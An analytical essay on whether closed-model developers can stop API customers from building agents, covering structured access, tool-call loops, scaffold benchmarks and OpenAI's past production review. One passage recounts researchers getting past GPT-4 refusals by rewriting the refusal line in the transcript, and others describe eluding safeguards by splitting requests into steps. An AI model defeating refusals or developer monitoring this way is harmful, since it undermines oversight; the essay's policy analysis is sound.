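# Can API usage policies stop customers from building agents on closed models?

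## What does selling a model only through an API let its developer control?

The companies that train the most capable AI models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A customer's program sends text to the server, the model produces a reply, and the customer decides what to do with it. Some customers build chat interfaces. Others build agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human input. Developers publish usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with a model, and can back those rules with warnings, limits or loss of access.

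The hardest case for customers would be if every leading developer sold only models that answer prompts and built no agents itself, such as coding assistants that edit files or browsers that shop on a user's behalf. Could customers still build agents with those models?

AI safety researchers have long discussed oracles, systems that only answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes building a non-agentic AI, acknowledges that an oracle's answers still affect the world because its users act on them. When a model is sold through an API (the interface through which a customer's program reaches the model), the user can be a program that acts on each answer within a second and sends back the next question.

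Much of the agent market already works roughly this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on one of three families of closed models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Apart from those three companies and some Chinese developers, no agent maker in the Index ran its own model. The Index covers only public products that need no programming to use and have either a large following or a sizeable company behind them, so it misses the agents that firms and individuals write for themselves. A model developer that wanted no agents on its model would have to stop those as well.

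### Model, API and scaffold

A model's weights are numbers that the developer sets through training, and they determine which output the model produces for each input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can use the model only through servers that the developer or its partners run.

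The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) places models on a seven-step scale of access. The scale starts with models that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. It then moves to models that people can use only through a particular application, such as the image generator Midjourney v7, then to models that customers can call from their own code, and then to models that customers can also fine-tune, or train further for their own needs. People often call all of these "closed". The remaining steps are public releases under licences of varying strictness.

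For agents, the important distinction on this scale is between access through the developer's own application and access through an API. Midjourney wrote the application that receives its model's output, whereas an API customer writes the receiving program and can change it at any time.

A travel firm that wants to sort its incoming email can write a short program that sends the text of each message to the model developer's server, along with a secret key that identifies the firm's account. The server runs the model and returns a word, such as "complaint", and the firm's program moves the message to the right folder. The developer's involvement ends when its server returns the word. If the firm changes its instructions to the model, the reply might instead be "search for flights to Lisbon on 3 May". The firm's program then runs the search, sends the results to the model and asks for the next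 step. The firm now has the beginnings of an agent, using the same API connection as before.

A reply of this second kind, in a set format that a program can read, is a tool call. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how the model returns a structured response, and the software around the model extracts the requested calls and carries them out. Engineers call that software the scaffold or the harness. *SIA* (2026) uses the two words interchangeably for every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the standing instructions sent with each request and the code that routes tool calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what the program assembles before a run and "harness" for what manages the run. The difference doesn't matter here, because a customer who builds an agent either writes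 both or gets both from someone else.

"Agent" is a looser word. Bengio and colleagues define one as a system that adaptively performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses almost the same wording and adds planning. Staufer and colleagues do not settle on a definition. They looked for autonomy, complex goals, direct effects on an environment and some generality, and as a practical test they asked whether a system could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. They also grade autonomy in five levels by what is left for the human to do, from operating the system to observing it, and they found single products that spanned several levels. A rule against agents would therefore need a cut-off on a scale of autonomy, and customers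 could move their systems along that scale by editing their own code.

### Structured access

The standard account of how APIs help with safety is called structured access and dates from 2022. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Toby Shevlane writes that a developer that publishes a model can't know how people use it or stop them, while withholding the model denies everyone its benefits and keeps outside researchers from studying its dangers. Structured access lets people use and study the model while it stays in the developer's possession. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what users do with the system and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Cloud services suit this purpose better than software on the user's own machine, which the user can take apart.

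Shevlane's example was GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI released through an API in 2020. Companies could build it into their products with OpenAI's approval. OpenAI banned some applications, such as targeted political advertising, and could monitor use and cut off violators. Shevlane saw this control as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can limit what the model does, or withdraw it, after learning that it causes serious harm.

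Selling a model only through an API protects it from modification and copying, but not completely. Some developers sell fine-tuning, which lets customers modify the model on the developer's terms. People can also copy a model indirectly through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, and that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models.

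But someone can build an agent without modifying or copying the model. A scaffold sends prompts and receives replies, which is the service the developer sells. The technical half of structured access, which doesn't depend on customers obeying rules, therefore gives no protection against agents as such. That leaves the restrictions on use, which work less well here than in Shevlane's example of political advertising. Someone who reads a text has a fair chance of telling whether it is meant as political advertising, but whether it drives an agent depends on what a program does with it afterwards. The developer can't see that program run, though the traffic may give hints.

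### What the developer keeps and what it gives up

The developer keeps the weights unless someone steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but noted that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. The developer also controls access, because every request carries a key linked to an account. It can slow or refuse requests, or close the account. It can log every prompt and reply, since they all pass through its servers, although it may promise some customers not to store them (an arrangement known as zero data retention). It can also change the model and roll out a fix to all users at once, whereas nobody can recall weights that are already public.

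A developer that controls the model also has some control over its behaviour. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and the model keeps that training whatever scaffold surrounds it. This gives some protection when the model runs as an agent, though perhaps less than in a chat. According to Bengio and colleagues, users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Scaffolds routinely break tasks into smaller steps, even when nobody is trying to deceive the model.

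The developer gives up control of the program that receives the model's output. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the model runs on remote servers and the harness runs in the user's own workspace, where it can reach the user's files. The paper's own safeguard, which pauses the agent and asks the user before private data goes out, must also run in the workspace because the agent's actions happen there.

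This is a significant loss. Bengio and colleagues list ways to monitor or restrain an AI system: screening its inputs and outputs, tracking its internal states, confining its actions to a sandbox (a closed-off environment in which it can do limited damage), and keeping a human in charge of important decisions. An API developer can do the first two, but the customer controls the sandbox and human oversight for tools it runs itself. Some engineers think the strongest safeguards are in the part of the agent the customer builds, which includes the list of tools the model receives. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* argues that the main defence should be to leave dangerous tools off that list, so that the model never sees a way to invoke them, because this is more robust than checking the agent's permissions as it runs.

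Two products in the Index show how OpenAI's control differs when another company builds the scaffold. OpenAI built both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent. It runs the agent on its own virtual computer, limits that computer's network access, and has the agent ask for the user's approval before steps such as a checkout. HubSpot, a business software company, also builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, but it provides the scaffold itself, and its customers configure the agents. Breeze agents ask for approval before acting by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it. HubSpot and its customers make that choice. Staufer and colleagues observe that such platforms cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use an agent, and that the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. OpenAI supplies only the model, so it is further removed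 from the agent's use than either HubSpot or its customers.

Closing a customer's account stops the model's replies, but it does not undo what the agent has already done, and the customer still has the scaffold. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index explicitly let users choose among models from different providers, so some builders can already switch providers by selecting another model. How much this weakens the threat of a cut-off depends on how good the alternatives are. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) similarly argued that restrictions on API access work against propaganda only while no public model is as effective and as easy to use.

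### Prevention, exclusion and interruption

Discussions of whether a developer can "stop" agents tend to run together three aims that need separate answers.

The aim of prevention is to stop every customer from building agents on the model, even a shopkeeper who wants an assistant to reorder stock. The aim of exclusion is to stop certain customers, such as a company under sanctions, from using the model at all, whether under their own name or someone else's. With interruption, the developer accepts that customers will build agents, and aims to find the harmful ones and cut them off before they do serious damage. For example, the developer might notice an agent trying stolen passwords on a hospital's network and close the account before the agent gets in.

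Even if a developer turned away everyone it meant to exclude, thousands of agents could still run on its model, because the customers it accepts build them too. Exclusion would not help if one of those agents went badly wrong or a thief got hold of an honest customer's key. Interruption begins only once an agent is running, so even if it worked every time, it would not prevent anyone from building one. It also would not keep a person out for good if they could open another account after the developer closed the first.

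If a developer could stop customers from building any harmful agents on its model, there would be none left to interrupt. Partial prevention is much less reassuring, because the agents that got past would tend to be those whose makers had disguised them as ordinary use, and those would also be the hardest to catch later. Even complete prevention would not exclude the sanctioned company from using the model, since its staff could still ask the model questions and act on the answers.

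The aims also require different knowledge. To exclude a customer, a developer needs to know who the customer is. To interrupt an agent, it needs to find out what the agent is doing in time to stop it. To prevent agents altogether, it needs to know what sort of program is calling the API, which the API does not show. Evidence about one aim may therefore be of little use in judging another. A long list of banned accounts suggests that a developer is interrupting something, but it is not evidence that the developer is preventing agents altogether, which a single working agent would disprove.

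A developer has six main means of pursuing these aims, and all of them act on its own side of the connection:

- Policy terms: the usage policy forbids certain uses, or agents altogether, and a customer who breaks it can lose access.
- Prior approval: the developer reviews an application before the customer may put it into service.
- Rate limits: the developer caps the number of requests, or the amount of text, that an account may use in a given time, and what it charges can have a similar effect.
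- Monitoring: the developer's staff or software examine prompts, replies and patterns of use for signs of a breach.
- Identity checks: the developer verifies who a customer is, before or during access, a practice that banks call "know your customer" or KYC.
- Vetted access: the developer releases a model, or some capability of it, only to customers it has approved individually.

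## How does a customer turn a closed model into an agent?

A customer can turn a closed model into an agent with very little code. In the SWE-agent project, researchers at Princeton and Stanford have published mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent whose core is about 100 lines of Python. A little more code connects it to a model and a computer.

### The loop

The customer's program starts with a goal in ordinary language and a list of actions it can carry out, each with a name, a description and the details the model must fill in. The program sends both to the model, which replies either with an answer or with the name of an action and its details. If the reply names an action, the program carries it out, adds the action and its result to the transcript, and sends the whole transcript back to the model. It repeats this until a reply names no action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains this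 cycle to customers in five steps.

The model keeps no memory between calls. OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends the full history with each request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). OpenAI's API also lets a request refer back to an earlier reply, but Codex doesn't use this option, partly so that it works for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to store. The server therefore receives an hour of seemingly continuous work as a series of separate requests, each usually longer than the last. This makes long runs expensive. The transcript can also outgrow what the model can take in at once, since an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one job. Codex deals with this by replacing a long transcript with a shorter version and continuing from there.

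In one variant, the developer runs the loop. Anthropic carries out web searches and a few other actions on its own servers, and limits how many times the model can repeat the loop before the reply comes back as "paused". The customer can then send the conversation back to let the model continue. A developer that wanted to prevent agents could switch this variant off, but that would have little effect because, by Anthropic's account, the vast majority of tool-use traffic involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

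### An order of flour in three calls

Suppose a bakery needs 200 kg of flour by Friday. The owner has a program with two functions. `get_quote` takes a supplier's name and a quantity and returns a price and a delivery day. `draft_order` saves an unsent order for the owner to review.

The first request contains the goal (find the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday, and draft an order), the names of three suppliers, and descriptions of the two functions. The reply contains three tool calls, one per supplier. In the format given in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each call has an identifier, the tool's name and an input, which here is a supplier's name and "200 kg". The reply also has a label showing that the model stopped to use a tool.

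The program now runs `get_quote` three times. Northgate would charge £182 and Harlow £168, both with delivery on Thursday. Fenn would charge £144 but can't deliver until Monday. The program then sends a second request, which contains everything in the first plus the model's three tool calls and the three results, each result with the identifier of the call it answers. The model replies with a single tool call, `draft_order`, with Harlow as the supplier, 200 kg as the quantity and £168 as the price.

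The program saves the draft and sends a third request, which contains everything so far plus a note that the draft is saved. The reply is a sentence telling the owner that Harlow is the cheapest supplier that can deliver in time and that the order is ready to check. It contains no tool call, so the program has nothing left to carry out and stops.

The program has now made four tool calls without help, which is enough to pass the practical test that Staufer and colleagues used to identify agents. It is still a fairly limited agent, because the owner has to send the order. But she could rewrite `draft_order` to place the order and pay for it. The model receives only a tool's description, not its code, so if she left the description unchanged, all three requests could stay the same.

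### Tool calls as text

If the developer removed tool calling from its API, the bakery could tell the model in its first request to end each reply with a line that starts with the word ACTION, followed by QUOTE or ORDER and the details. The program would find that line and act on it as before. Coding agents have worked this way. SWE-bench, a widely used test of how well agents fix real software faults, uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models. The 1.x versions of mini-SWE-agent picked the model's actions out of its ordinary text, and only the 2.x versions use tool calling.

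The developer could go further and train the model never to reply in a form that a program can read easily. That would inconvenience customers who want answers as spreadsheet rows, and customers could still build agents. The bakery's program could list the possible next steps and ask the model to pick A, B or C. A one-letter reply is enough to choose an action, and a model that couldn't answer multiple-choice questions would be of little use. If the model replied only in prose, the customer could use a small open-weight model to turn the prose into a command.

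Built-in tool calling adds reliability. On compatible models, OpenAI automatically constrains the details of a function call to a valid format, so the customer's program receives fewer replies that it can't parse. Anthropic publishes standard descriptions for common tools, such as running commands and editing files, and reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact descriptions. It says that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it would with a customer's own equivalents. Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no figure for the gain, but it is plausible that training on a format helps.

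Many customers who have no interest in agents also depend on that reliability. A shop's support chat may make one tool call to find out where a parcel is. An accounting firm may use tool calls only to get invoice totals in a fixed format. Anthropic advises customers to use a tool call instead of writing pattern-matching code to extract a decision from a reply. Without tool calls, all these customers would have to go back to writing such code. Agent builders would do the same, and they have more reason than most to make the effort.

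Model developers have instead helped customers build agents. In *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic invites customers to embed the loop from its coding agent, Claude Code, in their applications. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex, and Bolin notes that users can point Codex at any server that supports the type of API it uses. Even if both companies withdrew these offers, people would still have copies of the Codex scaffold.

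### The first agents, 2022–2023

The loop is older than built-in tool calling. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", in which a model alternates between writing its reasoning and naming an action. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) describes how the model looked things up through a simple Wikipedia interface while answering questions, which led it to invent fewer facts than models reasoning from memory alone. Engineers still call the plain loop a ReAct loop.

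The idea became widely known in the spring of 2023. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March. It used OpenAI's API to connect GPT-4 to a memory store and a set of actions. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, created BabyAGI. He told Kahn that he was mainly an investor rather than a software developer. His program kept a list of tasks, sent the first one to the model with the overall objective, stored the result, and had the model write new tasks and reorder the list. The original version only produced text, but other developers soon made versions that acted on the internet.

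Neither project needed OpenAI to provide a feature for agents. OpenAI's *Function calling* dates that feature to 13 June 2023 and notes that OpenAI had not trained earlier models for it. Auto-GPT told the model to respond only in JSON, a standard text format for data, and listed the commands the model could use.

These agents were not very good. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, written within weeks of Auto-GPT's release, compares them to newly graduated consultants who describe plausible solutions but can't carry them out. One agent planning a girl's birthday party tried to open a nonexistent file of her preferences. Others got stuck when a website returned an error, because the model did not infer that it might need to log in.

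METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, studied such agents more carefully. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from scaffolds around the GPT-4 and Claude APIs. At each step the model wrote its next action in plain text, and the scaffold parsed this and ran the command. They gave the agents 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to obtaining a student's login details by email (the student had agreed to take part, and staff intercepted the messages). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions and wrote a personalised message, but it had researched a different person with the same name.

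Kinniment and colleagues were not very reassured by this. They pointed out that they had tested four particular agents, and that better scaffolds or further training could improve the same models' performance. Agents have since become far more capable. For a developer that wants to limit them, it matters a lot whether the improvement came from the scaffolds, which customers control, or from the models.

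### How much comes from the scaffold?

Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and a loop, which allows a fairly clean comparison between models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with the later Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, published results with three different scaffolds all fell between 73.2% and 77.6%. Scaffolds made more difference to an older model, GPT-4o, which scored 23.2% with one and 38.8% with another.

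Scores from different teams are hard to compare because the teams may have set up their tests differently. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran their own tests of seven models with three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the full products Claude Code and OpenCode. They also repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model had a much larger effect. With mini-SWE-agent, the weakest model solved 13 and 15 of the 45 problems in two runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37.

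*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 642 longer programming tasks, using three open-weight models. The table gives results from both studies. The scaffolds in the last column add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model and source | Tasks | Solved with mini-SWE-agent | Solved with fuller scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Liu and Han) | 391 | 93.1% | Claude Code 95.1%, OpenCode 93.4% |
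| Qwen3.8-27B (Liu and Han) | 445 | 79.3% | Claude Code 78.2%, OpenCode 70.1% |
| Kimi K3 (Dan and colleagues) | 642 | 97.5% | Pi 96.0%, OpenCode 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (Dan and colleagues) | 642 | 95.6% | Pi 96.6%, OpenCode 96.4% |
| Inkling (Dan and colleagues) | 642 | 89.9% | Pi 84.1%, OpenCode 91.6% |

When the gaps are large, the fuller scaffold usually did worse than the minimal one. Qwen3.8-27B lost 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, which Liu and Han link to replies that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest problems. Scores above 95% leave little room for any scaffold to help, so these results may understate what a good scaffold can do on harder work.

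That worry applies less to METR's comparison, because its tasks vary widely in length. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the two companies' products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resampled results, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%, though that scaffold was more elaborate than a simple loop. METR cautions that both products are mostly meant for people who check in on the work, whereas its tests run the agent without human involvement.

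Other studies find that scaffolds matter more. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, where changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that started with only a command line and improved its own scaffold. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and better tools added 3.3, while changes to the standing instructions alone lowered the score by 2.3. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found that a weaker model scored between 56.1% and 58.1% on research tasks whichever scaffold it ran in, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 varied much more. The paper suggests that rigid scaffolds held the stronger model back and a minimal one let it work more freely.

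Part of the disagreement may come from what people count as the scaffold's contribution. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) separated two functions of a scaffold. It gives the model access to a computer, and it may also organise the work, for example by exploring several solutions in parallel or dividing the job among several agents. They tested both on machine-learning problems, allowing up to 24 hours per run. In the most restricted condition, the model had to write a complete program in one reply, and the scaffold ran it and returned any error. Letting the model read files and run commands itself improved results more than any other change they tried. Once the model could do this, elaborate search methods and teams of agents brought no significant gain. A single session with a few simple tools matched or beat four published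 systems on every strong model they tested.

The loop and the access to a computer matter a great deal, and customers can easily supply both. The elaborate parts, which take skill to build, seem to matter much less with a strong model, although they can affect costs. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of up to 40 times in the text processed per solved task. A developer could not keep agents weak by withholding its best scaffold, because each better model it released would tend to improve the agents customers had already built, with little or no change to their code.

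### Could a developer train a model to be a bad agent?

If most of an agent's ability comes from the model, the model's developer controls most of what the agent can do. The developer could try to train a model that answers questions well but does long tasks badly or refuses them. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this, so we have to judge it from indirect evidence and from how the agent loop works.

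A developer might hope to make its model slightly less reliable, so that it becomes useless for long runs but stays good enough for everyone else. The idea has some merit, because small errors add up over a long run. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time at 99% per step, and about 5% of the time at 97%.

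But lowering the success rate from 99% to 97% triples the number of mistakes, including for customers who ask single questions. Agent builders could also recover much of the loss. If the program can detect a wrong step and retry it once, and the second attempt fails independently of the first, the chance of failing a step drops from 3% to 0.09%, and a run of 100 steps succeeds about 91% of the time. Real checks are rarely that good, and models often repeat their mistakes. Still, programmers have tests that catch many errors, and scaffolds such as METR's already generate several possible actions and pick the one that rates highest. The degraded model might be worse for the accounting firm than for the person building a coding agent.

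A more promising approach would be to leave out the training that makes models good agents. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the final DeepSeek V4 models gained more from access to a computer than the preview versions did, which they take as a sign that fluency with tools matters more than size. They also suggest that this training has replaced elaborate scaffolds, since weaker models still benefit from a hand-designed workflow. If they are right, a developer that skipped the training would get worse agents, and customers would make up part of the difference with better scaffolds. The developer would also have to stop or police the sale of fine-tuning. Kinniment and colleagues expected that further training could make models substantially better agents even if it had another aim, such as making them helpful assistants.

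It is hard to say how much ordinary customers would lose from this. Someone who pastes an error message into a chat and asks for a fix relies on much the same skill as an agent that reads the error itself. Chat users and agents also both need a model that can keep track of a long contract or notice that an earlier answer was wrong. Some of the training is narrower, such as practice with particular tool formats, and a developer could probably drop it with little effect on people who only chat. I suspect this narrow part is also the easiest for a scaffold to replace, but the evidence is inconclusive.

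Developers could also train a model to work best with one scaffold. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on one scaffold's runs lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Such training might deter casual builders for a while. But a developer that offers no agent of its own would have no scaffold to train the model on. If it did offer one, customers could study how the agent behaved and copy its format.

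The remaining option is for the model to refuse. Models already refuse some requests when they run as agents. In the email task, the agent that Kinniment and colleagues tested refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions, because OpenAI had trained the model to refuse unethical requests. The task prompted these refusals, not the model's use as an agent. When the researchers replaced "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue, it usually didn't refuse again. They could make this edit because the scaffold keeps the transcript. A developer can make such edits harder, but customers still write the instructions and report the results of each action.

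Training a model to refuse all agentic work is even harder, because the model would have to recognise such work from the text it receives. The bakery's second request could read: "Here are three quotes for flour. Which is the cheapest that arrives by Friday? Please write the order." A baker might type exactly that, and a model that refused would be useless to her. If the model answered, the program could use the answer equally well. The program also doesn't have to send a long transcript that might reveal the request is part of agentic work. BabyAGI, for example, kept its task list on the customer's side and sent the model one task at a time.

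A phishing email is different because the text itself is harmful, so the model can refuse to write it whether a person or a program asks. Training a model to refuse harmful content can therefore stop some harmful agents partway through a run, but it doesn't stop the bakery's agent or most others.

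## Have usage policies ever forbidden agents?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently forbids customers from building agents. Both restrict what an agent may do, but most customers who follow those rules can deploy one without asking for approval. OpenAI was stricter between 2020 and 2022, when it reviewed applications before they could go live. Many of today's agents would probably have failed that review.

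### OpenAI's production review

OpenAI opened its API as a private beta in June 2020. Customers had to apply for access, then submit each proposed application for a mandatory "production review" before launching it (OpenAI, 2020). Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to address misuse.

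OpenAI called applications "open-ended" if they let people produce large amounts of text from any prompt they liked. It thought these were especially easy to misuse, and preferred applications that kept a human in the loop, capped the length of inputs and outputs, or stuck to certain topics.

OpenAI didn't mention agents, which few people were building from language models in 2020. Auto-GPT would have done badly in such a review, because it accepted whatever goal the user typed, then wrote its own prompts, and could run without anyone approving its steps. The bakery's flour-buying agent might have passed, since it does one job and the owner sends the order herself.

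Reviewers relied heavily on what applicants told them. In its old pre-launch form, OpenAI asked for a short description of the application, a video of each feature in use (with at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input) and an account of the safeguards. It typically replied within two business days. It also asked how many characters a user could enter, but told applicants not to count text that their program added to the prompt. An agent would have looked harmless on this measure, because its user types a sentence and the program adds thousands of words of instructions and results. A cap on output length would have been a minor obstacle, since a tool call may be a line or two long.

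By March 2021 more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) states that the company reviewed all applications, and that customers had to add safety measures such as rate limits, user verification or a human in the loop before going live. OpenAI also banned whole types of product. In February 2021 it clarified that customers could not build tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). It could have banned agents in the same way.

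Even a ban would have left a gap, because the review applied to applications that were about to go live, and customers had to be able to experiment before they had anything to submit. This arrangement is sensible for most software, since an unfinished product with no users can't do much harm. But an agent can do harm without users, because someone still "testing" one on their own computer can have it send real emails or probe real websites.

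### Project December

Project December shows how OpenAI dealt with an application it considered too open-ended during the review period. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, launched the chatbot service in 2020 using a borrowed beta-testing credential. GPT-3 could only continue a piece of text, so to make it hold a conversation, Rohrer's program sent the whole dialogue back to the model with each new message, as he explained on the podcast CodeNewbie. Agent scaffolds resend their transcripts in much the same way.

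Rohrer supplied several ready-made characters, including a friendly one called Samantha and a hostile AI that wanted to destroy humanity. Users could also write their own. One user, Joshua Barbeau, made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée, and a newspaper told his story in July 2021.

Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity to meet the demand. Within days of the article, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI told him it was worried that people could train their chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes an email in which OpenAI told Rohrer that his product broke its guidelines in many ways and offered to help him fix it. OpenAI's conditions were that he stop users from creating their own chatbots, filter out sensitive topics, and install a tool to monitor conversations for toxic language.

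Rohrer refused. He argued that judging whether a text is safe requires fully understanding language, and that only GPT-3, the system OpenAI didn't trust, had that understanding. He also objected to the monitoring because he considered these conversations about as private as a conversation can be.

On 1 September 2021 Rohrer published an email from OpenAI ending his access, which he called Samantha's "death sentence". Futurism reports that Samantha then ran on weaker models until he shut it down. On 11 September he claimed that OpenAI was searching all customers' prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that used it. Gadgets 360 (2021) repeats the claim, but the only evidence for it is Rohrer's word. An article in The Next Web (2021) called Project December a "silly little snake oil project" that OpenAI had no reason to support.

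Project December was not an agent, since a person typed every other message. OpenAI would have had at least as much reason to object to a program that needed no one to type. But the case also shows how easily a product could get around the review. The Algorithmic Bridge assumes that OpenAI approved Project December's launch, because OpenAI's rules required its consent first, but the borrowed credential makes that doubtful. Either way, the service ran for about a year, and OpenAI seems to have stepped in only after Rohrer asked for more capacity and the newspaper wrote about it. OpenAI could then cut off his access to GPT-3, but he kept his program and connected it to other models.

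### The end of the review

OpenAI dismantled the review in stages. OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist for API access that November, which it attributed to progress on its safeguards, and anyone in a supported country could then sign up and experiment. It still reviewed applications before they went live. From 25 October 2022, customers could launch as soon as they had submitted the form, without waiting for the result, provided they complied with its policies. On 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring.

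Richards uploaded Auto-GPT less than five months later. The review probably wouldn't have stopped it, because Richards published code that people then ran on their own computers with their own API keys. OpenAI would have had to review each of those people, or decide that publishing code counts as launching an application. Customers were already unsure whether a product could ask its users to bring their own keys, and debated this in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a thread on the company's forum. One participant pointed out that OpenAI couldn't enforce a rule against storing those keys, or detect when someone broke it.

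According to a notice quoted in the same thread, OpenAI ended registration because it believed monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". The quoted notice gives no figures, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make things easier for customers. Still, its experience up to then gave it some grounds for believing that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively.

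OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected. Its guidelines had concentrated on dangers such as misleading political content and malware, but it also encountered spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of outputs because it feared that propagandists would generate long misleading articles. When it allowed longer texts in a pilot study, it found that the limits had made little difference to how often customers broke the rules.

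If reviewers don't know what misuse will look like, they will ask applicants the wrong questions. People who monitor actual use have a better chance of noticing new kinds of misuse. But the review may have prevented a good deal of misuse without leaving any evidence of it, because the number of offenders OpenAI caught after granting them access doesn't include those it turned away or those who never bothered to apply.

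### What the policies say now

OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, forbids many uses, such as fraud, weapons development and breaking into other people's systems, whether a person or an agent does the work. The rule that affects agents most concerns sensitive areas such as housing, employment, credit and medicine. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred customers from automating "high-stakes decisions" in these areas without human review. The new version refers instead to high-stakes "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services.

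The change closes a possible loophole. A landlord's own software might pick a tenant to evict, and the landlord's agent might then send the notice. Under the old wording, the landlord could argue that the agent had only carried out a decision made elsewhere, but the new wording requires human review for sending the notice too. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* describes this part of the revision only as a clarification of the requirements for high-stakes uses, but the wording fits what agents do. The change doesn't affect the bakery, because buying flour hardly affects anyone's rights.

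Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, makes users responsible for "agents they build or deploy", including what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic therefore assumes that customers will build agents. Consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with people outside the customer's organisation must disclose that they are AI. If an agent gives an individual legal or medical advice, or recommends whom to hire, a qualified person must review the advice or recommendation before anyone relies on it.

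Anthropic's rules for machinery allow even more autonomy. For example, a customer can have Claude operate a robot that moves pallets around a warehouse where people work, without anyone approving each movement. But a qualified person must be able to watch the robot and stop it at any time, and the robot must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's servers. Something other than the model, such as the robot's own controller, must limit the robot's speed and force.

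Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives examples of prohibited uses of agents, such as tracking people without notice or consent, building websites that imitate real ones, rigging online polls, installing malware and running networks of fake accounts. Most of these would be just as objectionable if a person did them by hand. Some take much less effort with an agent, which is presumably why Anthropic lists "scaled abuse" under its own heading.

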